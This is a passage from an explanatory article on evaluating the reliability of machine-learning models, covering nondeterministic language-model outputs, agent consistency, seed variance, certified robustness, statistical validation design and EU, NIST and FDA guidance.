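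Which kinds of repetition matter depends on who is using the result. A researcher who says that a training method improves robustness needs to know how a second training run would turn out, because the claim covers every model the method might produce. A hospital that has bought one finished model doesn't need to know this.

### Identical calls to a language model

An ordinary image classifier gives practically the same output each time it processes the same file, but a language model often gives different outputs for the same input, even when it always picks the most probable token. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to rounding.

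Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. A graphics chip usually processes several prompts together in a *batch*, and the other prompts can affect that order. Two identical calls can therefore produce slightly different raw scores.

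The softmax function determines how much this matters. If rounding changes a token's lead over the alternatives by a small amount $\delta$, its probability $p$ changes by about

$$\Delta p \approx p(1-p)\,\delta.$$

A $\delta$ of 0.1 moves a probability of 50% by 2.5 points, but moves one of 99% by only 0.1.

Fu and colleagues observed this pattern in four models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, which they ran 50 times per configuration on four kinds of chip. Probabilities between about 10% and 90% varied noticeably, while those near 0% or 100% barely changed. Larger batches increased the variation, but the choice of model or chip made little difference. For roughly 90% of the candidate tokens, the probability moved by less than 0.01 points, but most of those tokens had probabilities near zero, so this figure is a poor guide to how much probabilities vary when two tokens are almost equally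 likely. The experiments used one chip at a time, and spreading a model over several chips could add further variation.

If two tokens are nearly tied, rounding can decide which one the model writes, and the rest of the answer may then differ too. If 3% of a model's answers change between identical calls, a 14% flip rate after rewording the questions isn't entirely due to the new wording. Repeating the original questions unchanged gives the baseline flip rate.

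### Agents that succeed on some days

Small differences have more chances to change the result when a model works as an *agent*, using software tools to carry out tasks in many steps. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes a study of 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with over 500 benchmark runs and five runs per task. The current version of that study, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), covers 15 models on two benchmarks.

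One of their twelve measures is *outcome consistency*. If $p_t$ is the share of runs in which the agent completed task $t$, its score over $T$ tasks is

$$\frac{(2p_1 - 1)^2 + (2p_2 - 1)^2 + \dots + (2p_T - 1)^2}{T}.$$

A task adds 1 to the sum if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Suppose two agents both have 70% accuracy. The first always completes seven of the ten tasks and always fails the other three, so its consistency is 1. The second has a 70% chance of success on every task, so its consistency is 0.4² = 0.16. The first agent is easier to work with, because its users can learn which three tasks not to give it.

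This formula overstates consistency when there are few runs. Over five runs, the second agent would score 0.33 on average, and an agent that succeeds by coin toss would score 0.20 instead of 0. The score also depends on accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues describe their measures as independent of it. At 50% accuracy the score can be anything from 0 to 1, but at 90% it can't fall below 0.8² = 0.64, because few failures leave little room for inconsistency.

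Their measure of robustness to rewording divides accuracy on reworded instructions by accuracy on the original ones and caps the result at 1. Because of the cap, chance variation in accuracy can make an agent look fragile even when rewording has no effect. For example, if an agent with 70% accuracy happens to score either 66% or 74% on the reworded tasks, the two ratios are 0.94 and 1, which average 0.97.

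Rabanser and colleagues found that reliability improved much less than accuracy over 24 months of model releases. According to the Princeton University comment, agents often handled technical failures well, such as a tool timing out, but remained vulnerable to rephrased instructions. The comparison over time ends with models from late 2025, so it can't show whether the latest ones are more consistent.

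Wrong answer keys in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, also distorted the results by making agents that were confidently right look overconfident. When the researchers kept only tasks with verified answers, almost every agent's confidence scored better as a predictor of success. Rerunning a benchmark with such errors would reproduce the distortion each time, so good repeatability doesn't rule them out.

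### Photographing the same patient twice

Rerunning a model on the same image file can't show whether its output would change if a nurse took the picture again. *Improving the repeatability of deep learning models with Monte Carlo dropout* (Lemay, Hoebel and colleagues, 2022) describes a network that scored photographs of the cervix from 0 (normal) to 1 (precancerous). It gave scores of 0.01 and 0.98 to two photographs of the same precancerous cervix taken during the same visit.

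The study tested networks on four medical tasks and measured repeatability in two ways. The *disagreement rate* is the share of patients for whom the network assigned different classes to images from the same visit. The *95% limits of agreement* enclose 95% of the differences between scores for the same patient, given here as a percentage of the full scale. The table compares ordinary two-class networks with ones that used Monte Carlo dropout and averaged 50 predictions per image. Retinopathy of prematurity is an eye disease of premature babies.

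| Task | Disagreement, ordinary | Disagreement, dropout | Limits, ordinary | Limits, dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee osteoarthritis | 5% | 2% | 27% | 11% |
| Precancer of the cervix | 23% | 13% | 68% | 33% |
| Breast density | 22% | 19% | 58% | 48% |
| Retinopathy of prematurity | 31% | 25% | 88% | 55% |

Across all the classifiers, including those with more than two classes, dropout lowered the disagreement rate by 7 points on average and narrowed the limits by 16 points. Accuracy improved in most cases, and the average Brier score fell by 0.031. About 20 predictions per image were enough to get the full benefit. Averaging these predictions helped most near the boundary between classes, where ordinary networks tend to switch abruptly from one confident prediction to the other.

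Earlier experiments on simple curves showed that the spread of dropout predictions can be a poor measure of uncertainty. This doesn't conflict with the findings of Lemay and colleagues, who use the average of the predictions instead.

Disagreement also sets a lower limit on the number of errors, even when the diagnosis is unknown. If a two-class network gives two photographs of the same cervix different classes, one of the answers must be wrong. A disagreement rate of 23% therefore means that at least 11.5% of the paired photographs were misclassified. The true share can be much higher, because the network may make the same mistake on both photographs. This network's overall accuracy was only 73%.

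The four tasks test slightly different things. Only the cervix photographs are strict repeats. For the knees, the researchers had one X-ray per visit and mirrored it to make the second, a change the networks had also seen in training. For breasts and eyes, they compared different standard views, and the eye networks had trained on only one of those views. Dropout didn't reliably help networks that predicted severity as a number. For the eye disease, the disagreement rate of these networks rose from 16% to 47% with dropout.

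Lemay and colleagues also trained each network only once, so some of the difference between the ordinary and dropout networks may come from random variation between training runs.

### Training the model again

Training begins with random weights and goes through the examples in random order, so each seed produces a different network. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure *underspecified* if it can return many models that do equally well on clean data. These models may behave very differently on other data. Similarly, (3, 7) and (9, 1) both satisfy $x + y = 10$, so a test has to check something besides the sum, such as the difference, to distinguish them.

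They applied this idea to image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records. In each area, they retrained models, changing only choices that didn't affect performance on clean data, such as the random seed. Models that scored the same on clean data gave different results on stress tests, which included tests on corrupted photographs.

With underspecification, some copies of the network pass the stress test and others fail, so a good result for one copy is weak evidence about the next. Misleading training data causes a different problem. If doctors had drawn ink marks around most of the cancerous moles in a training set, every copy would learn to rely on the ink and would fail on unmarked skin.

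The seed seems to matter much less for clean accuracy. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, trained the same CIFAR-10 network 60,000 times. Accuracy averaged 94.42% with a standard deviation of 0.15 points, and the best and worst runs were 1.4 points apart. To check whether the highest-scoring networks were really better, Jordan split the test set in half. The quarter of networks that scored highest on the first half beat the average by only 0.02 points on the second.

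Nearly all of the variation came from *which* test pictures each network happened to get wrong. If a share $\varepsilon_i$ of the networks gets picture $i$ wrong, and mistakes on different pictures are independent, the variance of accuracy on $n$ pictures is

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i).$$

This predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, close to the observed 0.149. Jordan estimates that the variance in accuracy on an unlimited supply of new pictures is about 20 times smaller than on this test set, giving a standard deviation of roughly 0.03 points.

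For two classes, one can predict the variation from the error rate alone, using the calibration property that explained why disagreement between networks matches their error. If a share $q$ of the networks calls a picture a cat, then $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$ equals $q(1-q)$ whether or not the picture shows a cat. If the votes are calibrated, the expected error is $2q(1-q)$, which is twice as much. The variance of accuracy is therefore the error rate divided by $2n$. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so the formula doesn't strictly apply, but with an error rate of 5.58% and 10,000 pictures it gives a standard deviation of 0.17 points, not far from the measured value.

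Jordan names distribution shift as one of two exceptions. When test images differ from the training images, networks trained from different seeds differ in real quality, as D'Amour and colleagues found. Comparing robustness therefore takes more than one training run, even though a single run may be enough to compare clean accuracy.

The other exception is unstable training, and a recent language model may be an example. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, trained one model three times to reason in Greek, changing only the seed. The three runs scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. This 7.7-point range was larger than any effect of data or training method they had measured. In the weak run, the model did not give its final answer in the requested format on 41% of questions, compared with 10% and 3% in the others, so formatting may explain part of the drop. Three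 runs are too few to estimate how often such a drop occurs.

### Certified robustness over ten seeds

The most extreme variation across seeds is in mathematical guarantees. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten small networks on handwritten digits, stopping each at about 99.4% accuracy. They gave a verification program five minutes per image to prove that no change of up to 0.007 to any pixel value could alter the network's answer.

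On average the program succeeded for 54.3% of 100 images, but its success rate varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 28.9 points and a range of 83 points. The standard deviation of accuracy was only 0.057 points.

Chance in the choice of images can't explain this, since independent outcomes on 100 images would give a standard deviation of at most 5 points. The ranking also held up when Le and Cao split the images in half, with a correlation of at least 0.966 between the numbers of proofs in the two halves. The better digit networks really were better by this measure, unlike Jordan's lucky networks.

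But the size of the spread depends on the chosen limit. The average share of certified images dropped from 81.6% at a limit of 0.006 to 22.3% at 0.008, or about 30 points for every 0.001. A spread of 29 points therefore means that the networks' tolerance differs by roughly 0.001, or about 14% of the limit, which is a real difference but a much less dramatic one. An image also counts as uncertified if the program runs out of time.

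When the networks sorted photographs of Mars by whether they showed frost, the standard deviation was 4.9 to 6.3 points at five of six limits. Chance could account for most of this variation. The correlation between halves was also lower, falling to 0.31 at one limit.

Le and Cao compare their results with 11 papers on improving certified robustness. None of these papers reported confidence intervals, and the largest improvement was 9.85 points. The comparison is a good reason to ask for results from several seeds, but it doesn't show that the improvements were due to chance, because Le and Cao trained their networks in the ordinary way and networks trained specifically for certification may vary less.

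Repeating only the evaluation would not have shown any of this. For *RobustBench*, a public ranking of robust image models, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) ran a standard set of attacks on four finished models, using four seeds for each. Accuracy under attack had a standard deviation of at most 0.018 points across seeds. The seeds affected only the random choices within the attacks, so the small spread shows that the attack procedure is repeatable, but not how a retrained copy of the model would perform.

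### Two models with the same scores and different readings

Models can also pass the same tests and still give systematically different predictions. In *What Do Learned Models Measure?*, Žliobaitė (2026) trained two simple models to estimate air temperature from different but overlapping sets of chemical sensors, which is a bigger change than a new seed. On data from a later period, the two had similar errors and calibration, and both got worse at a similar rate as noise increased. But the difference between their estimates varied with the temperature.

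For example, suppose model A reads 1° too high on cold days and 1° too low on hot days, while model B does the reverse. Both have a mean squared error of 1. If a weather station replaced A with B, winters would appear 2° colder and summers 2° hotter in its records.

Žliobaitė calls the missing property *measurement stability*. Testing for it means measuring the same quantity with different models and checking whether the readings agree, whereas a robustness test changes the input while keeping the model fixed. Žliobaitė argues that no test of a single model can establish measurement stability.

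That is true of agreement itself, but testing one model can still reveal part of the problem if the true values are known. If the difference between two models depends on the temperature, at least one model's error must depend on it too. Plotting each model's error against the true temperature would show this dependence, which an overall average hides.

### File formats and software versions

Even a careful repetition can give a different result if the files differ in ways nobody notices. For example, the published ImageNet-C files are lightly compressed, but a tester who runs the corruption code directly gets uncompressed images. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, tested one network on both versions of the images with the strongest Gaussian noise. Its accuracy was 57% on the uncompressed images and 10% on the published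 files. People can hardly see the difference between the two versions of one picture, but the network labelled the uncompressed version "space shuttle" with 99% confidence and the compressed version "submarine" with 52% confidence.

That network had trained on images with added Gaussian noise. An ordinary network of the same design lost far less accuracy. Its average accuracy over all five severities of Gaussian noise was 40.3% without compression and 36.6% with it. The first network had probably adapted closely to uncompressed noise, so slight compression undid much of the benefit. A comparison of the two training methods could therefore give very different results depending on the file format.

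Software versions usually have smaller effects. Croce and colleagues noticed that switching between versions of two common programming libraries changed a model's accuracy on clean ImageNet images by up to 0.16 percentage points, or eight of 5,000 images. They suspect the versions resize images slightly differently, and they used the same versions throughout their benchmark. They don't expect such differences to affect the ranking, but eight images could matter when two models are nearly equal.

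### Splitting the variation into parts

A tester who knows how much each source contributes can see which kind of repetition would make a result more certain. Let $y_{isr}$ be 1 if the model trained with seed $s$ gets item $i$ right in run $r$, and 0 otherwise. A simple way to split it is

$$y_{isr} = \mu + a_i + b_s + c_{is} + e_{isr}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall accuracy, $a_i$ reflects how easy the item is, and $b_s$ how good that training run was overall. The term $c_{is}$ captures items that one trained model gets right and another gets wrong, and $e_{isr}$ is the variation between identical runs. With $n$ items, $S$ seeds and $K$ runs of each combination, the variance of the average score is

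$$\frac{\sigma_a^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_b^2}{S} + \frac{\sigma_c^2}{nS} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{nSK}.$$

In terms of this formula, Jordan found that $\sigma_b^2$ was tiny on clean images and that most of the variation between seeds came from $c_{is}$, whose effect shrinks as the test set grows. Under distribution shift $\sigma_b^2$ can be large, and adding more images does not reduce it.

The table uses invented values for a perturbed test with about 80% accuracy: $\sigma_a^2 = 0.10$, $\sigma_b^2 = 0.0004$, and 0.03 for each of the other two.

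| Design | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 500 items, one seed, one run | 2.7 points |
| Ten runs instead of one | 2.6 points |
| Ten times as many items | 2.1 points |
| Ten seeds instead of one | 1.6 points |

All three extensions require ten times as many predictions, but repeating identical runs barely helps here. It would help more if the model gave a different answer each time. To estimate the four parts, the tester runs every trained model on every item several times. Differences between identical runs give $\sigma_e^2$, and differences between the models' averages give $\sigma_b^2$ once the tester subtracts the contributions of the other sources.

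Someone who can reach a model only through its provider's interface can't retrain it, so they can measure only how results vary across test items and repeated runs. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) analysed 22 language models on three benchmarks in this situation. Their report, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST AI 800-3), distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, which is accuracy on the exact questions in the test, from *generalized accuracy*, which is accuracy on all similar questions that could have been in it.

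The standard error depends on whether we are estimating benchmark accuracy or generalized accuracy. Suppose a model answers 200 questions five times each with 80% accuracy, and the variance is 0.10 between questions and 0.06 within them. For benchmark accuracy, only the variation within questions counts, so the standard error is $\sqrt{0.06/1000}$, or 0.8 points. For generalized accuracy, the variation between questions also counts, so the standard error is $\sqrt{0.10/200 + 0.06/1000}$, or 2.4 points. Keller and colleagues found pairs of models that differ clearly on the benchmark even though the evidence that they differ on similar questions is weak.

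They estimate generalized accuracy with a *generalized linear mixed model*. In a simple version, model $m$ answers question $i$ correctly with probability $p_{mi}$, where

$$\ln\frac{p_{mi}}{1-p_{mi}} = \theta_m - d_i.$$

Each model $m$ has an ability $\theta_m$, and the difficulty $d_i$ comes from a bell-shaped distribution. Because the method estimates the difficulties using all 22 models, it gave narrower intervals than plain averages did. It also requires extra assumptions, such as the shape of the distribution, which the tester has to check.

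NIST's *New Report*, the announcement of AI 800-3, illustrates the split with two tasks on which the models averaged about 83%, word problems about small tables and judging whether a logical argument is valid. On the table problems, results on the same question were more consistent, and the questions differed more from each other. On the logic problems, more of the variation came from inconsistent results on the same question. A developer could look for the table questions that models get wrong, but such a list would be less useful for the logic problems, because a model that fails a question in one run may well answer it correctly in the next.

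## How is a complete validation carried out and judged?

Testers should settle most of a validation, including the pass mark, the perturbations and the measure, before they see any results. Someone who chooses any of these afterwards can usually find a combination that the model passes. The protocol below uses an invented example, an app that identifies plant diseases from farmers' phone photographs.

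1. State the intended use and derive the pass criteria from it. The app shows its diagnosis if the confidence is at least 90% and otherwise sends the photograph to an agronomist. This rule makes sense if a wrong diagnosis costs ten times as much as a check, because a check then pays off whenever the chance of an error is above 10%. It also needs accurate confidences. The developers therefore require at least 75% accuracy up to severity 3 and a calibration gap between −5 and +5 points at every severity. They set no minimum accuracy for severities 4 and 5, where a photograph may no longer show the disease.
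2. Divide the data into three parts, for training, for fitting the confidence correction, and for the final test. Divide them by farm, because two pictures of the same field are nearly the same picture.
3. Fix the perturbations and severities. The developers may use noise, compression, motion blur and poor focus while they work. Low light and glare, which look different from these, appear only in the final test.
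4. Train the model five times with different seeds, fit a temperature for each run, and freeze everything.
5. Run the final test once, on clean photographs and on every combination of perturbation and severity.
6. For each condition, report accuracy, flip rate, the signed calibration gap, a proper score such as the Brier score, and discrimination, all with confidence intervals. Anyone who adds ECE should correct its upward bias.
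7. Compare the intervals with the criteria and decide.

The right pass mark depends on who acts on the answer. Princeton University notes that an agent with 90% accuracy may be good enough to assist a person but not to work alone.

Chen and colleagues warn that randomly splitting one database produces test data that resemble the training data too closely, and they prefer test data from other sites. They also warn that many products filter out poor images before the model sees them. This matters a great deal with damaged inputs, because the rejected images are often the hard ones and ignoring them can inflate the measured accuracy. Suppose the app rejects 400 of 2,000 blurred photographs and gets 1,440 of the other 1,600 right. Its accuracy is 90% if the tester ignores the rejections and 72% if every rejection counts as a failure. A report should give both figures.

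### Locking the test subjects away

*Real-Time Musculoskeletal Surrogates for Pediatric Cerebral Palsy* (Alam, 2026) is a very small example of what a locked test can reveal. Alam trained a network to estimate muscle forces and muscle lengths from a child's walk, as a fast substitute for a slow simulation. Of the nine children in the data, Alam used six for development, each time training on five and checking on the sixth. The data from the other three, one for each level of severity, was locked away. Only the training data contained perturbations, such as sensor noise and missing channels. Alam then froze the design and tested it once on the locked data.

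The network estimated muscle lengths well but forces poorly, as measured by $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average, and negative for worse ones. For force, $R^2$ was a reasonably good 0.61 when the three children in the locked test set were pooled. Calculated separately for each child, it was −1.05, 0.24 and 0.73, so for one child the network did worse than always guessing that child's average force.

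A pooled score can hide this because some children's muscles produce much more force than others'. Suppose one child's true forces are 90 and 110 newtons and another's are 490 and 510. A model that predicts 110 and 90 for the first child, and 510 and 490 for the second, gets the direction of change wrong for both. Its $R^2$ is −3 for each child, yet the pooled value is 0.99 because the model correctly predicts much higher forces for the stronger child.

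Alam also tested uncertainty estimates. The study ran the frozen network 100 times with muscle strengths and body measurements altered by up to 5%, and used the spread of the outputs to form intervals meant to contain the true value 90% of the time. The intervals contained the true value for 4.35% of the forces and 0.70% of the lengths. Like other estimates based on perturbation, the spread doesn't capture errors common to all the runs, and here those errors were much larger than the spread.

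The locked data contain 2,706 time points from only three children, each recorded once. That is enough to expose intervals that fail this badly, but if coverage had been 88%, it would not have been enough to tell whether that coverage would hold for other children. The "true" forces also came from a simulation, because forces inside a leg are hard to measure.

### How precise are 300,000 predictions?

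The plant app's final test uses 5 training runs, 6 perturbations, 5 severities and 2,000 photographs, which makes 300,000 perturbed predictions. These predictions are far from independent, because the same 2,000 photographs and the same five trained models appear in every condition. The standard error of 0.07 points that independent predictions would give for an 80% accuracy therefore does not apply.

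For one condition, such as motion blur at severity 3, there are two errors to combine. The error from having only 2,000 photographs is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{2000}} \approx 0.9 \text{ points.}$$

If accuracy varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, the error from having only five runs is

$$\frac{2}{\sqrt{5}} \approx 0.9 \text{ points.}$$

Together they give a standard error of $\sqrt{0.9^2 + 0.9^2} \approx 1.3$ points, and a 95% interval of about ±2.5 points. This interval is slightly too wide because the spread between runs already includes a little of the chance variation from individual photographs. A full split into variance components would separate the two.

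Because the two errors are equal, reducing only one of them does little to lower the combined error. Using four times as many photographs would lower it from 1.3 to 1.0 points, as would using four times as many training runs instead. Averaging over all 30 conditions helps only to a limited extent, because an easy set of photographs or a lucky set of runs tends to raise accuracy in all of them.

For one finished model, the error from training runs drops out and the interval narrows to about ±1.8 points.

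### Reading the results

Chen and colleagues describe a pass rule that compares a confidence limit, not the estimate, with a goal set in advance. If the interval is ±2.5 points and the minimum is 75%, a measured accuracy of 77% isn't enough, because the true accuracy could be 74.5%. The developers would need to measure about 77.5%.

Here are invented results for the plant app, averaged over the five runs. The table uses the same ±2.5 points for accuracy and the calibration gap.

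| Condition | Accuracy | Flip rate | Calibration gap | Brier score, right or wrong | AUROC | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 90% | – | +1 | 0.08 | 0.80 | Pass |
| Compression, severity 3 | 86% | 7% | +2 | 0.11 | 0.79 | Pass |
| Motion blur, severity 3 | 77% | 17% | +2 | 0.15 | 0.78 | Undecided |
| Low light, severity 3 | 80% | 14% | +9 | 0.15 | 0.74 | Fail |
| Low light, severity 5 | 45% | 52% | +12 | 0.25 | 0.62 | Fail |

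Motion blur and low light at severity 3 have the same Brier score but need different remedies. Under motion blur the confidences are fine, and the only doubt is whether accuracy reaches 75%. More photographs and runs could settle that, but only if the plan allowed for them from the start, because someone who keeps adding data until the model passes has a good chance of passing a bad model.

The model's calibration clearly fails in low light, one of the two perturbations that the developers had not worked with. They could have the app refuse dark photographs and count the refusals, or add dark photographs to the data used to fit the correction. Either way, they need a new final test set, because the results of this one have influenced the model. They also need a new unfamiliar perturbation to replace low light, which they have now worked with.

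If the developers check thirty conditions for any difference between their model and an older one, a 5% false alarm rate in each will produce one or two false alarms on average. They can prevent this by naming the most important comparison beforehand or by using a stricter limit for each comparison. Requiring a pass in *every* condition makes a good model more likely to fail by chance, since it has to pass thirty times, but it doesn't make a bad model more likely to pass.

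### Comparing two models on the same inputs

Suppose model A gets 81% of the 2,000 perturbed photographs right and model B gets 79%. If each had its own set of photographs, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.3 points, so 2 points could easily be chance. Testing both on the same photographs gives a much sharper answer:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 1,500 | 120 |
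| A wrong | 80 | 300 |

The two models are both right or both wrong on 1,800 photographs, so the comparison depends on the other 200, where only one model is right. If the models were equally good, each of those 200 would be like a coin toss, and the difference between the number won by each model would have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{200} \approx 14$. The actual difference is 40, or 2.8 standard deviations, which is unlikely to be chance.

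In general, if A alone is right on a share $b$ of the inputs and B alone on a share $c$, the standard error of the difference over $n$ inputs is

$$\sqrt{\frac{b + c - (b-c)^2}{n}},$$

which is 0.7 points here. Pairing helps because some photographs are hard for every model, and that shared difficulty drops out of the difference. Chen and colleagues recommend it for the same reason when a device competes with a doctor or another device, so that neither gets the easier patients.

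The same approach works for the Brier score if the tester subtracts one model's score from the other's on each photograph. ECE and AUROC aren't averages over single photographs, so the tester has to resample the photographs at random many times, keeping both models' predictions for each photograph together, and recompute the difference each time.

Pairing doesn't remove random variation between training runs. The table shows the smallest observed difference whose 95% interval would exclude zero, assuming 80% accuracy, 2,000 inputs and, for the paired rows, models that differ in correctness on 10% of the inputs.

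| What the tester compares | Standard error | Smallest clear difference |
|---|---|---|
| Two finished models, different inputs | 1.3 points | 2.5 points |
| Two finished models, same inputs | 0.7 points | 1.4 points |
| Two training methods, five runs each, different inputs | 1.8 points | 3.5 points |
| Two training methods, five runs each, same inputs | 1.4 points | 2.8 points |

The plant app's developers can tell two finished models apart when they differ by 2 points, but they can't conclude that one training method is 2 points better than another. They would need about 16 runs of each method to do that. With only five runs, the estimated spread between runs is uncertain, so the true limits in the last two rows are a little higher.

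A true difference of exactly 2.8 points would still go undetected in about half of such tests. Chen and colleagues suggest planning tests that succeed more than 80% of the time when the device really works. In the last row, that requires a true difference of about 4 points.

### One score or several?

Five measures in 31 conditions make 155 numbers, and a buyer has to choose one model. Rehman and Shafique (2026), in *BRUCE*, offer a single score for this purpose, the Robustness Corruption Index. They tested seven models that read both images and text on chemistry and mathematics questions, with blurred, low-contrast, rotated or cropped pictures. The index is the plain average of four terms, and lower is better:

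- the relative accuracy loss
- the absolute change in ECE
- the loss of variety in the model's answers, measured by entropy
- a severity score for the kinds of failure among answers that went from right to wrong

Fixing the index's formula in advance stops developers from advertising whichever measure suits their model. Rehman and Shafique weighted each kind of damage equally because there is no theory of which kind matters more. Other weightings gave scores that correlated with theirs at about 0.95 to 0.99.

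But a high correlation across all models doesn't establish the order of two models with close scores, and some of the published rankings are odd. On one set of chemistry questions, Claude Opus 4.7 got none of the clean questions right and had an index of 0.298, while GPT-4.1, which tied for the highest clean accuracy at 21.7%, had a worse index of 0.312. Accuracy that starts at zero can't fall, and the relative accuracy loss is then undefined because the formula divides by clean accuracy.

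The zero is suspicious. The same model got 13.6% right in a separate test that cropped away parts of the pictures, so the cause may be how it formatted its answers. Rehman and Shafique reject an implementation error because the result recurred when they repeated the run, but they do not settle on another cause. The percentages are also consistent with a test of only 46 questions, far too few to rank models by a difference of 0.014.

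On another chemistry set, LLaVA-NeXT's accuracy was 39.4% both before and after corruption, and its index was 0.182. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 85.1% to 80.3%, but its index was better, at 0.100. Something other than accuracy must account for this, but the published table gives only the total, so readers can't tell what.

Two features of the formula would be problems even with more data. It uses the absolute change in ECE, so a model whose ECE falls from 10 points to 3 gets the same penalty as one whose ECE rises from 3 to 10. And when a model doesn't report confidences, the index averages only the other three terms. If those are 0.20, 0.10 and 0.30, and the change in ECE is 0.04, the index is 0.16 with the ECE term and 0.20 without it, so the same behaviour gets different scores depending on whether the provider reveals confidences. Rehman and Shafique say that leaving the term out neither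 helps nor harms a model, but that is true only if the missing term would have equalled the average of the others.

Princeton University recommends scoring each aspect of reliability separately and notes that aviation and nuclear engineering stopped relying on a single number long ago. Its researchers do use an overall score to track progress across model generations. This seems reasonable, because a trend across many models doesn't determine whether any one of them is safe to use.

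When deciding about a particular model, it's better to apply the separate criteria first, so that good accuracy can't make up for dangerous overconfidence. A single score can then rank the models that remain. The Brier score suits this better than an average of unrelated terms, because it is a proper scoring rule and its parts share one scale.

### What official documents ask for

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness and to perform consistently, but it gives no figures and doesn't mention calibration. A tester therefore can't take the 5-point limit on the calibration gap from the law.

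These rules don't apply yet. They take effect on 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline (2025, updated October 2026). Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that the second group includes medical devices and that the dates won't move if the technical standards are late.

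A system that follows a *harmonised standard* counts as complying with the law unless an authority shows otherwise, but only once the European Commission has listed that standard in the EU's Official Journal. These standards are late, and by October 2026 the European standards bodies had published only one, on quality management. The standard on accuracy and robustness was planned as prEN 18229-2, and guides from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, such as the *Robustness guideline*, still use that name.

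Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), from Luxembourg, shows that this number now belongs to a draft on transparency. Accuracy and robustness have become separate parts. *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project entry from the German standards institute DIN, lists robustness as Part 5, and another DIN entry lists accuracy as Part 4. Both entries give a start date of 4 August 2026, and neither lists a draft. A year earlier, the standards bodies had planned to have the whole set available by the end of 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*.

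Work on unfinished standards is confidential until a public consultation, as ETUC's *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) notes, so outsiders can't check whether either part will contain a threshold. In the meantime, the Spanish guides offer non-binding advice. Mondaq's *AESIA's Specialised Technical Guides To Support Compliance* reports that they advise developers to choose accuracy measures that suit the intended purpose, keep test data out of tuning, and attach a measure of uncertainty to the system's output.

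In the United States, NIST released the first public draft of AI 800-2, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, on 30 January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. The draft describes voluntary practices for choosing and running benchmarks for language models, and for analysing and reporting the results. The separate NIST AI 800-3 covers statistical models. Princeton University commented that the draft mentions robustness and sensitivity to prompts but doesn't ask testers to collect the model's confidence. Without confidence values, testers can't measure the calibration gap, so they can't apply a limit to it. Princeton asked NIST to add confidence, repeated runs and perturbation tests.

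The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance on AI-enabled device software in January 2025. FDA guidance is not binding. Chen and colleagues, who work at the agency but don't speak for it in their paper, give more detailed statistical advice. They want developers to evaluate both calibration and discrimination when a device reports a risk, and they suggest testing the device's sensitivity to rotation, lighting and random noise as part of a repeatability study. They give no general pass mark for any of these, and developers set a goal for each device before the study begins.
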